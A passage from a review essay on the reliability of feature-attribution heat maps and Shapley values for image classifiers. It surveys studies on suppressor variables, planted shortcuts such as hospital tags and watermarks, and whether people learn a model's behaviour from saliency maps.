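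They then trained ten networks on each of five tables of data and three image collections. For 20 test examples per network, they used the scores to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but on images every method was close to guessing. But the image tests treated each pixel as a feature, while readers of a heat map usually care about a region. The theorem extends to groups of features, but these experiments don't show how well the scores work for a whole tag.

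The worst case also matters if a developer has something to hide, because researchers have built models whose explanations look innocent. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) mentions this possibility.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. For a shortcut, the question might be whether the output changes by at least ε when a feature moves by up to δ. The developer tries n random values of the feature in that range and calls the model sensitive if the output ever changes. If the model truly ignores the feature, this test never raises a false alarm. If the model is sensitive, the test detects it with a probability of at least

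1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

The developer has to know or assume L, a limit on how fast the output can change. This limit rules out a model whose output changes only within a range so narrow that the samples would miss it. The theorem about attribution scores still holds for models with such a limit, so the direct test works even in cases where the scores can fail.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a detection probability of 1 − 0.6ⁿ after n runs, so five runs detect a sensitive model 92% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten watermark pixels that can vary separately, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that detecting a sensitive model over 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000 runs.

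A real watermark covers far more than ten pixels, so testing every combination is impractical. But a developer can fade the whole mark in and out as if it were one feature, which takes only a few runs per picture. Lapuschkin and colleagues did something similar with the copyright tag on the horse pictures. The developer must already suspect the watermark to run this test, and a heat map may still be useful for suggesting what to test.

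### A feature can matter to the model and say nothing about the label

An attribution map can also be correct about the model but mislead a reader who wants to learn about the disease. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects blood pressure but is unrelated to age. Because blood pressure also varies with age, a good model has to use age to correct for that variation.

In the simplest version, z is 1 if a patient has the disease and 0 if not, and d is the effect of age. The label is y = z. The model receives blood pressure, x₁ = z + d, and age, x₂ = d. The best model subtracts one from the other:

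x₁ − x₂ = (z + d) − d = z

Suppose there are four equally common kinds of patient:

| Patient | Disease (y) | Blood pressure (x₁) | Age (x₂) | Model output (x₁ − x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Age is independent of the disease, since half the patients in each group are old. Blood pressure alone can't separate A from D. Together the two features give a perfect diagnosis, with weights of 1 and −1, so a gradient map that ignores signs colours age as strongly as blood pressure.

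Age is a suppressor variable here, as the watermark on the cats and dogs may have been. A suppressor can get a larger weight than the informative feature. If the noise in the informative feature x₁ and the suppressor x₂ has correlation c and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the weight of x₂ is −c × s₁/s₂ times the weight of x₁. With c = 0.8 and s₁ five times s₂, the suppressor's weight is four times as large in magnitude.

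The map is faithful, because the model depends on age. Removal tests confirm this, because the model wrongly diagnoses patient D when a tester sets age to 0. But a doctor would be wrong to conclude from the map that age is a sign of the disease.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) applies this argument to the flu example from LIME's original paper. LIME may highlight a symptom only because the model uses it to correct another, so a doctor can't safely accept or reject the prediction by comparing the highlights with medical knowledge. Haufe and colleagues make a similar point about a hiring model that gives weight to sex or race. The model may be discriminating, or it may be removing that attribute's influence from other features.

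Even the word "uses" is ambiguous here. Raising only the age field by 1 lowers the output by 1, but when a patient grows older, blood pressure rises as well and the output stays the same.

### The association requirement and the reply to it

Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum condition for feature attribution, the statistical association property:

if a method marks feature xⱼ as important, then xⱼ and y are not independent

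They list the gradient, LRP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and SHAP among the methods that violate it. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives the scores of many methods for a two-feature problem and finds a few that give the suppressor exactly zero. One of them, PATTERN, scores each feature by how it varies with the model's output. In the example, the output equals z. Age doesn't vary with z, so it scores 0, while blood pressure contains z and gets a positive score.

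PATTERN was designed for linear models. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to non-linear ones. Its method fits a simple model near one input, as LIME does, and then converts that model's weights in a similar way to PATTERN. On a benchmark with known answers, it highlighted fewer uninformative features than the alternatives.

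The obvious reply is that the requirement confuses explaining the model with explaining the data. Editing the age field changes the output, so a map that leaves age blank omits part of how the model works. Before Haufe and colleagues wrote their critique, Chen, Janizek and colleagues had drawn this distinction in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). They argued that the right choice depends on the application, using credit risk as an example where the aim is to explain the model and biological discovery as one where the aim is to explain the data.

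Their paper compares two versions of Shapley values that treat missing features differently. The interventional version fills in a missing feature without regard to the others, while the conditional version uses only values that fit the features already known. For patient D, whose output of 0 is 0.5 below average, the two versions give:

| Version | Blood pressure | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | −0.5 |
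| Conditional | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The interventional version gives age all the credit because D's blood pressure is exactly average. The conditional version still gives age half the credit, so being "true to the data", as this version is, doesn't satisfy the association requirement.

The conditional version can also credit a feature that the model never reads. Suppose a model's output is x₁, which is 0 or 1 equally often, and x₂ is a copy of x₁. When both are 1, each feature gets a score of 0.25, although changing x₂ alone would not change the output. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a debate over whether such indirect influence should count. A score that counts indirect influence would be a poor guide for a developer who needs to know whether the network reads the tag.

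The interventional version also has a drawback. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports the objection that this version tests the model on combinations of features that never occur in the data, which can produce implausibly large scores when features are highly correlated.

The reply is right that the association requirement fails as a test of faithfulness. A developer about to delete the age field needs to know that the model will fail without it. But Haufe and colleagues object mainly to how people use the scores, and on that point they have the stronger case. The doctor in the flu example treats highlighted symptoms as medical evidence, which makes sense only if the symptoms are associated with flu.

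The requirement is also too weak to identify shortcuts. A hospital tag is associated with pneumonia in the training data, so a method could highlight it and satisfy the requirement. Haufe and colleagues call the requirement necessary but not sufficient, and say that telling a shortcut from a genuine sign requires knowing how the data arose. *Scrutinizing XAI* says the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields.

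### When the deciding feature scores zero

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, object to Shapley values on logical grounds. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. Both hospital tags in the earlier example are relevant, because either one alone guarantees the diagnosis. Marques-Silva and Huang show that an irrelevant feature can have a larger Shapley value than a relevant one.

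The published version, *Explainability is Not a Game*, uses a model that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. It predicts 1 for every honours student. Among other students, it predicts 4 for arts students from non-urban households, 7 for arts students from urban households, and 0 for those who don't study arts. The example student is an honours student from an urban household who studies sciences. Her honours status alone guarantees the prediction of 1, so the other two features are irrelevant.

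Her honours status nevertheless gets a Shapley value of 0. The calculation averages the prediction over all students who match what is known so far, then adds the fact that she is an honours student:

| Already known | Average prediction | After adding "honours" | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.42 | 1 | −0.42 | 1/3 |
| Urban | 1.67 | 1 | −0.67 | 1/6 |
| Sciences | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | 1/6 |
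| Urban and sciences | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | 1/3 |

The weighted changes cancel exactly. Her urban household gets a score of 0.08 and her field of study gets −0.5. If the model predicted 2 and 3 for the arts students instead of 4 and 7, her honours status would rank first, with a score of 0.28. The ranking of her features therefore depends on predictions for students quite unlike her.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, respond to objections to their earlier reports. The most important is that Shapley values and logical relevance are different measures of importance, so a conflict between them refutes neither. Huang and Marques-Silva reply that a score of 0 for the feature that settles the prediction seems bound to mislead people. They also quote earlier researchers who promoted Shapley values by promising that a feature with no influence would get a score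 of 0.

The defence is mathematically correct. A Shapley value measures how far a feature moves the prediction from the average, and for the honours student those movements cancel. But accepting the defence means no longer reading the top-ranked feature as the main reason for the answer, which is how people ordinarily read the scores. Relevance is also limited. A feature is either relevant or not, so relevance can't show which of two relevant features matters more.

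Another objection is that the counterexamples are small and artificial. Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features and found that, for 61.7% of them, Shapley values ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one on at least one input. Counted by input, the rate was about 10%, and an irrelevant feature ranked first in only about 0.2% of cases. In two decision trees from earlier publications, the misranking affected 19.7% and about 17% of inputs. These calculations assume that every combination of feature values is equally likely, which is rarely true of real data. Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for complex classifiers, so the rate for image networks is unknown.

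Critics also pointed out that other definitions of Shapley values exist. Huang and Marques-Silva report that versions with a baseline input did even worse in their first experiments. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) concludes that the problem is what SHAP counts as the "winnings", not Shapley's way of dividing them, and proposes a corrected score. For example, if the winnings were 1 for any set of features that guaranteed the prediction and 0 for any other set, the student's honours status would get 1 and her other features 0.

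Any such correction is likely to take a lot of computation for large models. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) notes that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple kinds of classifier. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can always give a score of zero to exactly the irrelevant features.

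## Using heat maps to find a defective model before deployment

A developer can test directly whether a network relies on a hospital tag, but only after thinking of the tag. The strongest safety claim for heat maps is that they alert developers to features they hadn't thought to test. The developer looks through some maps, notices a highlight in the wrong place and holds the model back. Several well-known studies report such successes, but results were weaker when researchers planted shortcuts in a model without telling the people reading the maps.

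### Wolves and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. The classifier was right about eight and wrong about a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it distinguished huskies from wolves. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again. Three evaluators judged whether each student had named snow or the background.

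| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the test was fairly easy. Snow fills much of a picture, the ten examples included a mistake in each direction, and 12 students worked out the answer without any explanation. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from the second look.

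Ribeiro and colleagues also tested people with no expertise in machine learning, using the newsgroup classifier that relied on header words such as "Posting". Online workers compared its explanations with those of the cleaned-up version and were good at picking the version that did better on web pages, even though the other was more accurate on the test set. Other workers deleted suspicious words from the worse classifier over three rounds, and each chain of workers took about 11 minutes in total. The classifier's accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers had never seen those pages.

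The workers could recognise such words as irrelevant just by knowing what atheism and Christianity are. In a simulation of the choice, the user could identify the ten artificial features from the start and marked them as untrustworthy whenever they appeared in an explanation. A developer looking at X-rays may not know in advance which features to distrust.

### COVID-19 models and the letters on X-rays

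In 2020, several groups published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt this kind of model. The 408 positive X-rays came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, while the 112,120 negative ones came from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources would therefore predict the disease.

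The team first tested the model on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, where it lost half its predictive performance. Simpler networks had the same problem. The team then computed heat maps with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baseline inputs. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, and the letters that radiographers add to mark the patient's left or right side.

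The team also trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. It redrew negative X-rays to look positive and positive ones to look negative. The redrawn images had different lungs, as they should, but often had different letters and borders too.

Finally, the team edited the X-rays. In one experiment, they swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Judging by the reported p-values, none had as large an effect on the positive image, and only four did on the negative one. Moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray up to the top corners also raised the predicted odds.

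DeGrave and colleagues found the problem by testing on outside data, used the maps and redrawn images to identify possible causes, and confirmed those causes with the edits. These experiments support a narrower claim than their conclusion that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics. The maps alone would have been weak evidence, because Integrated Gradients can highlight a conspicuous watermark that has little effect on the network's answers. The researchers also had reason to suspect the letters, because they knew of Zech and colleagues' earlier work on pneumonia networks.

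Outside tests alone can miss a shortcut, however, because it may work at the second hospital too. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, so a model could use either as a shortcut and still pass. Heat maps may not reveal these shortcuts either, since a patient's sex does not appear in one place on an X-ray.

### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

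Many developers now build classifiers on top of unsupervised models, which learn from large collections of images without labels for any particular task. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) built a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and their captions. Its accuracy, averaged equally over positive and negative cases, was 88.6%. It classified every test image from the NIH correctly, but it wrongly found COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 negative test images (40%) from a more varied online collection.

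An ordinary heat map explains the score for a class, and an unsupervised model may have no classes. PubMedCLIP turns an image x into a list of numbers, Φ₁(x), Φ₂(x) and so on. The similarity of two images is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. The team used BiLRP, an extension of LRP that divides this similarity among pairs of regions:

score(i, j) = Σₖ LRPᵢ(Φₖ(x)) × LRPⱼ(Φₖ(x′))

Here LRPᵢ(Φₖ(x)) is the share of the k-th number that LRP assigns to region i of the first image, and the other factor is the corresponding share for region j of the second. For pairs of COVID-positive X-rays, the high scores linked text printed on one image to text printed on the other. The analysis did not require information about which collection each X-ray came from.

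CLIP, a general-purpose model, similarly relied on a logo in pictures of garbage trucks. When the team added a logo to every picture in a test on trucks, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. After they removed the internal feature maps that responded most to text, accuracy was 85.2% without the logos and 85.0% with them. The success of this repair is better evidence that the model had relied on text than the heat maps are.

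In another case, factory inspection software compared photographs of products with photographs of flawless ones and flagged large differences. Its pixel maps mostly highlighted real defects, with some of the score spread over the background. The team also divided the scores by level of detail and found that the background scores came mainly from very fine detail unrelated to defects. When they switched to a smoother way of shrinking the photographs, which removes this detail, the share of defects that the software missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring the input restored almost all the lost performance.

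These are real successes, but the team were experts, and several of them had helped invent LRP. Earlier work had also already reported the logo shortcut in other models. The most convincing discovery is the reliance on fine detail, which a developer who looked only at the ordinary pixel maps could easily have missed.

### Planting a shortcut and hiding it

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* how well explanations work for someone who doesn't already suspect a problem. They imagined an engineer who receives a finished network for diagnosing knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag.

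The researchers planted three shortcuts: a tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. Each appeared in the training images of only one class. In the bone-age task, where the model sorts X-rays of hands into five age groups, that class was "pre-puberty". The other tasks were grading knee arthritis and recognising ten breeds of dog.

To check that a network had learned the shortcut, the team defined a spurious score:

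spurious score = P(answer is "pre-puberty" with the tag, given that it was something else without the tag)

If a network classifies 100 X-rays as something other than "pre-puberty" and adding the tag changes 90 of those answers to "pre-puberty", its score is 0.9. The team called a network defective if its score was above 0.85. A normal network had to score below 0.1 for every class and all three shortcuts.

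They then used SSIM, the image-similarity score from the sanity checks, to compare heat maps in three situations:

- **Known shortcut.** How closely does the defective network's map of a tagged X-ray match an ideal map that highlights only the tag? A high score is good.
- **Unknown shortcut.** How similar are the defective and normal networks' maps of the same untagged X-ray? A high score is bad, because the defective network then looks normal.
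- **False alarm.** How similar are the two networks' maps of the same tagged X-ray? A high score is bad, because the normal network then looks defective. A variant compares the normal network's map with the ideal tag-only map.

The results for the tag in the bone-age task were:

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known shortcut (higher is better) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
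| Unknown shortcut (lower is better) | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm (lower is better) | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the tag-only map (lower is better) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

By the paper's rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high.

The maps reflected the tag when the network relied on it and the X-ray contained it. Guided backpropagation scored highest but did worst on the other measures, as expected of a method that tends to redraw its input. For the blurred background, the known-shortcut scores fell to between 0.13 and 0.21, so the maps failed to show the blur even in pictures that contained it.

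False alarms were common because the normal network's maps matched the tag-only map nearly as well as the defective network's did. On the dog photographs, the normal network's gradient maps matched it slightly better (0.76) than the defective network's (0.71). Similarly, in the re-test of the horse finding, heat maps highlighted watermarks whether or not the watermarks had been useful in training.

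Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal unknown shortcuts, but scores of 0.35 to 0.39 are weak similarity on their own scale, so the two networks' maps of untagged X-rays did differ. The engineer in their example, however, has only one network and therefore no other maps to compare. Two normal networks might also produce different maps if their training began from different random weights. The scores alone therefore don't show whether someone reading the maps could notice the defect.

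### Would people recommend the defective model?

The team put the question to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. Some participants saw only the classifier's predictions. Others also saw one of three kinds of explanation:

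- SmoothGrad heat maps.
- Concept scores from a method called TCAV. The user supplies example pictures of a concept, such as a hospital tag, and TCAV measures how sensitive a class is to that concept inside the network.
- The training images with the most influence on the prediction.

The median ratings were:

| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
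|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without explanations, the typical participant would have recommended the defective model. SmoothGrad lowered the median from 4 to 3 in both groups. The median reached 2, a recommendation against the model, only among warned participants who saw concept scores. The paper concludes that no method led people to definitively reject a defective model unless they knew about the shortcut.

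The fall from 4 to 3 is nevertheless some evidence for heat maps. Participants who saw SmoothGrad gave the normal model a 4, so they were not just rating both models lower. Those who saw influential training images gave both models a 3. For SmoothGrad, the difference from the predictions-only condition was statistically significant in the unwarned group but not in the warned one.

A company has to release a model or hold it back, and 3 is the middle of the scale. A 3 would stop the defective model if the company releases only models that reviewers recommend, but not if it releases every model they don't oppose. The median also doesn't show how many reviewers changed their minds. If 13 of 25 reviewers give a 4 and the other 12 give a 3, the median is 4, and a single reviewer changing from 4 to 3 lowers it to 3. A participant who gives a 3 also may not have found the shortcut, and a developer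 who feels only vaguely uneasy about a model doesn't yet know what to fix.

An earlier study, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), gives a better idea of what people look at. Its 54 participants acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. For a model that relied on backgrounds, the median ratings were 2 with the gradient, 2 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. Most participants said that the map did not highlight what they had expected, but some recommended the model anyway. Every participant saw heat maps, so the study can't show how much the maps contributed.

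Participants rejected other defective models more firmly. For models trained on some wrong labels, the medians were 1, 2 and 1, but participants said they had relied mainly on the models' incorrect answers. Such answers would not reveal a shortcut if a model were tested only on data where the shortcut works. The researchers add that participants may have judged by the answers partly because dog breeds are a familiar subject.

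The same paper tested which kinds of defect appear in heat maps. In one experiment, every bird in the training set appeared against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The resulting network could sort empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, and its heat maps highlighted the background. For all 15 methods, the similarity to the expected map was between 0.78 and 0.98, but these scores are less impressive because the expected map was partly built from each method's own map of the empty background. When the maps were compared with a plain outline of the background, most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which had done best in the ROAR test, scored below 0.08.

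Other defects were much harder to see. The team compared maps of the same training image from two networks, one that had learned the correct label and one that had learned a wrong label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so the maps gave little sign of the error. The team also gave pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits. Its gradient maps looked moderately similar to those of a network trained on clothing, with an SSIM of 0.7, although the two networks' rankings of the pixels were almost uncorrelated. A developer judging by eye might not notice that a network was processing images unlike anything in its training data.

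### Why the shortcut usually has to be in the picture

A heat map colours the parts of a single picture, so if that picture has no hospital tag, the map has no tag to highlight, no matter how much the network relies on tags in other pictures. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) gives this as the reason individual explanations can look valid even when the model is defective.

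A developer who inspects a random sample may therefore never come across the evidence. If a fraction q of the images have the tag, the chance that none of n maps includes it is

(1 − q)ⁿ

About a fifth of the horse pictures had the copyright tag, so a developer who looked at heat maps for 20 random horse pictures would miss the tag 1% of the time. If 2% of the pictures had the tag, the developer would miss it 67% of the time.

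Besides finding a tagged picture, the reader needs a heat map that explains the class associated with the tag, according to Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 study. In the bone-age task, that means asking why the network answered "pre-puberty". The reader must then notice the highlight and recognise that a tag shouldn't matter. Each step is much easier for someone who already suspects the tag, so they advise using heat maps to confirm a suspicion about a visible shortcut, though their false-alarm results suggest that even the confirmation needs a further test.

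Heat maps sometimes reveal a shortcut even in pictures that lack it, though they usually don't. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network that learned to recognise cars by a white square in one corner. On pictures without the square, the highest score still fell on the empty corner 92% of the time with Grad-CAM and 56% of the time with a plain saliency map. This is probably because the network had learned to use that corner, so the absence of a square also affected its answer. Such a heat map can help when a mark always appears in the same place, but the developer still has to guess what is missing there.

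### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that heat maps may contain evidence of unknown shortcuts even if people can't see it. For each of three planted shortcuts, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They then trained a classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to tell from a single explanation which kind had produced it. They tested it on the remaining 30 of each, where guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

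One shortcut was a small square in the corner of pictures of simple flat shapes. With Integrated Gradients, the classifier's accuracy was 0.80 overall. On pictures without the square, it was 0.84 for the class that the square indicated and 0.59 for other classes. On a dataset of three-dimensional shapes, accuracy was 1.00 for every kind of picture, including those where Cardozo and colleagues found no visible sign of the shortcut.

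The SSIM measures have also been criticised because they barely distinguished ideal maps from pure noise in a test with artificial maps. The unknown-shortcut score was 0.991 for ideal maps and 0.996 for noise, and the known-shortcut score was 1.000 for ideal maps and 0.965 for noise. Results from these measures in other settings, including the bone-age figures, therefore need careful interpretation.

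However, the classifier doesn't solve the developer's problem. To train it, the team needed dozens of networks with the shortcut it was meant to detect, so somebody had to know about the shortcut first. The pictures were also much simpler than X-rays. Still, the experiment shows that heat maps can contain information about a shortcut, which is a reason to look for ways to extract it without knowing the shortcut in advance.

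### Looking at many maps together

A developer can look for defects by comparing many heat maps at once. SpRAy, the program that revealed the blue padding around pictures of aeroplanes, links each heat map to the ones most similar to it and looks for groups with few links between them. A tag that appears in a small share of the images can then form a separate group, so the developer doesn't have to come across it by chance. The images must still include some with the tag, and a person has to work out what each group means.

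Several newer methods summarise heat maps in other ways. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) combines the scores for recognisable parts of a picture, such as the eyes. A watermark stood out in the summary once about 15% of the training images had it, but the researchers had added it to every test image they explained. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) finds recurring patterns in where a model uses shortcuts, but its method works only if the relevant sensitive attributes are known in advance.

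*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) comes closer to a blind search. The researchers planted five misleading sounds in training data, and the models learned four of them as shortcuts. The method clearly identified three of the four, but it reported the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms for models without shortcuts, which is much better than the heat maps did with hospital tags, though the number of cases was small.

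Other researchers want to remove the human inspector. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) maps the connections between concepts inside a vision transformer and flags concepts that the model relies on but that rarely accompany the class in unbiased data. It gives examples for freight cars and hummingbirds. The approach requires a fair idea of what unbiased data look like, and it requires the right concepts, which can be hard to find. Adebayo and colleagues tried an automatic method that treats segments of pictures as concepts, but it isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

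### Tracing a prediction back to the training images

The tag may be in the training images even if it is missing from the picture being explained. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) search the training images for such features. They trained a network to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to training pictures of sheep. The network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. Grad-CAM's map of one such mistake mainly highlighted the sheep, so it did not reveal the cause.

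Their method first finds the training images that most affected the prediction. For each one, it compares two gradients, which describe how the network's weights would have to change to reduce its error on the training image and on the test image:

influence = cos(gradient for the training image, gradient for the test image)

A value near 1 means that learning from the training image would also help with the test image, and a negative value means it would hurt. The method then measures how a tiny change to each pixel of the training image would affect this influence, and shows the result as a heat map. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training image was a sheep with a red square, and the map highlighted the square.

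Bacha and George also checked the method on 1,000 pairs of training and test images. They kept only the highest-ranked 20% of the pixels in each training image, gave the network one more training step on what was left, and measured its error on the test image. The error fell by 0.078 on average, but rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20%. The advantage shrank as they kept more pixels and was no longer statistically significant at 70%.

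A developer can use this method without suspecting the square, so it answers Adebayo and colleagues more directly than the classifier trained on known shortcuts does. But it requires access to the training data, which a hospital buying a finished model may not have. The evidence on shortcuts also comes from a single, vivid planted mark, and no study tested whether developers would find a subtler one. In the sheep example, the search began with a mistake on a picture without the red square, so the developer first had to test the network on pictures without the shortcut.

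## What people learn about a model from its heat maps

If heat maps teach people how a network decides, people who have studied the maps should predict its answers better. Researchers test this with forward simulation, in which a person sees a new input and predicts the model's output. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) also describes counterfactual simulation, in which the person changes one feature of the input so that the model gives a different answer. Experiments on heat maps for images have used forward simulation and simpler judgements, such as whether the model is right.

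Participants usually start by studying some inputs and the model's answers to them. One group also sees the heat maps, while another trains without them for comparison, because people can learn a good deal from the answers alone. Participants then predict the model's answers for new inputs. Their score is the share of predictions that match the model's answers, whether or not those answers are correct, so knowing what a wolf looks like doesn't help when the model calls a wolf a husky.

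Forward simulation measures people's understanding of a model separately from the decisions they make with it. *CoAX* (2026) treats understanding a model's predictions as a prerequisite for people and AI to work well together. Forward simulation also doesn't rely on how convincing people find a map. Colin and colleagues hide the maps during the test because showing them can make the results misleading. For example, a method that coloured the picture red for "wolf" and blue for "husky" would let people predict the network's answers perfectly without learning anything about how it decides.

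### Predicting a network's mistakes

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar ones from the training set. The network had correctly found the animal in six, missed it in three, and reported an animal that wasn't there in three. Half the participants also saw LRP heat maps of the 12 examples.

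Participants with heat maps correctly predicted 60.7% of the network's outputs, compared with 55.1% for those without. The difference was less than one photograph out of 14 and barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

Participants had the most trouble predicting the network's mistakes. Across both groups, they were right 79.4% of the time when the network had correctly found the animal, 46.9% when it had reported one that wasn't there, and 36.7% when it had missed one. They expected the network to be right 67.3% of the time, but it was right about only six of the 14 photographs. The researchers had deliberately chosen many photographs that the network got wrong, so some of this overconfidence comes from the design. A participant who answered "yes, it will report the animal" every time would have scored 71%, more than either group's average.

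The maps had a much larger effect on what people believed about the network. When the researchers asked which features it responded to, 83.9% of the features named by the group with maps were things a map can mark, such as ears, legs or the animal's outline, compared with 54.6% in the group without maps. The group without maps mentioned colour and background more often. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that maps may draw attention away from properties such as brightness and contrast, which can affect the output but have no location in the picture. When the network missed an animal, the map highlighted very little, so participants had few clues about what had gone wrong.

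The study didn't check which features the network used, so it can't show whether the maps made people's beliefs more accurate. The maps came from LRP-αβ, a version of LRP that strongly highlighted watermarks in Clark and colleagues' experiment, whether or not they had been useful in training.

### Wolves, leaves and foxes

Colin and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 1,150 participants, three tasks and six attribution methods. Participants studied five pictures with the network's answers and heat maps, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures without maps. They did this three times, with new pictures each time. One comparison group saw no maps. Another saw maps that were made without using the network and highlighted conspicuous parts of the picture, in case any colourful overlay made people pay more attention.

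In the first task, a network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, as in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment. Half its answers were wrong, so people who judged by the animal would do no better than chance. The second task used leaves from two plant families that people can't easily tell apart by shape. In the third, the network often confused red foxes with kit foxes, and again half the answers were wrong. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions over the three tests:

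| What participants saw in training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62 | 75 | 60 |
| Map that ignores the network | 59 | 77 | 56 |
| Gradient | 66 | 85 | 60 |
| Gradient × input | 66 | 80 | 57 |
| Integrated Gradients | 71 | 83 | 59 |
| SmoothGrad | 74 | 85 | 56 |
| Occlusion | 75 | 83 | 55 |
| Grad-CAM | 82 | 83 | 54 |

Grad-CAM clearly helped people discover the background shortcut in the wolf task. After only five training pictures, people who saw its maps correctly predicted 77.6% of the model's answers, compared with 55.7% for people without maps. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also gave significant improvements. For the leaves, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients gave significant improvements. The gradient had been one of the least useful methods for the wolves, so a method's success on one task did not reliably predict its success on another.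 For the foxes, no method did significantly better than showing no map.

This is good evidence that heat maps can teach people something true about a network. But the background is an easy shortcut to spot, as it was in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment.

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, found similarly mixed results in a review of 68 experiments with heat maps for images. Of the 47 that included a comparison without explanations, 55.3% showed a benefit, 70.2% showed no effect and 29.8% showed harm. The figures add up to more than 100% because many experiments had more than one result. No study in which people predicted the model's output showed a consistent benefit. The most favourable evidence was for spotting biased or defective models, although it includes Adebayo and colleagues' 2020 study, in which every participant saw heat maps.

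### Believing explanations of wrong answers

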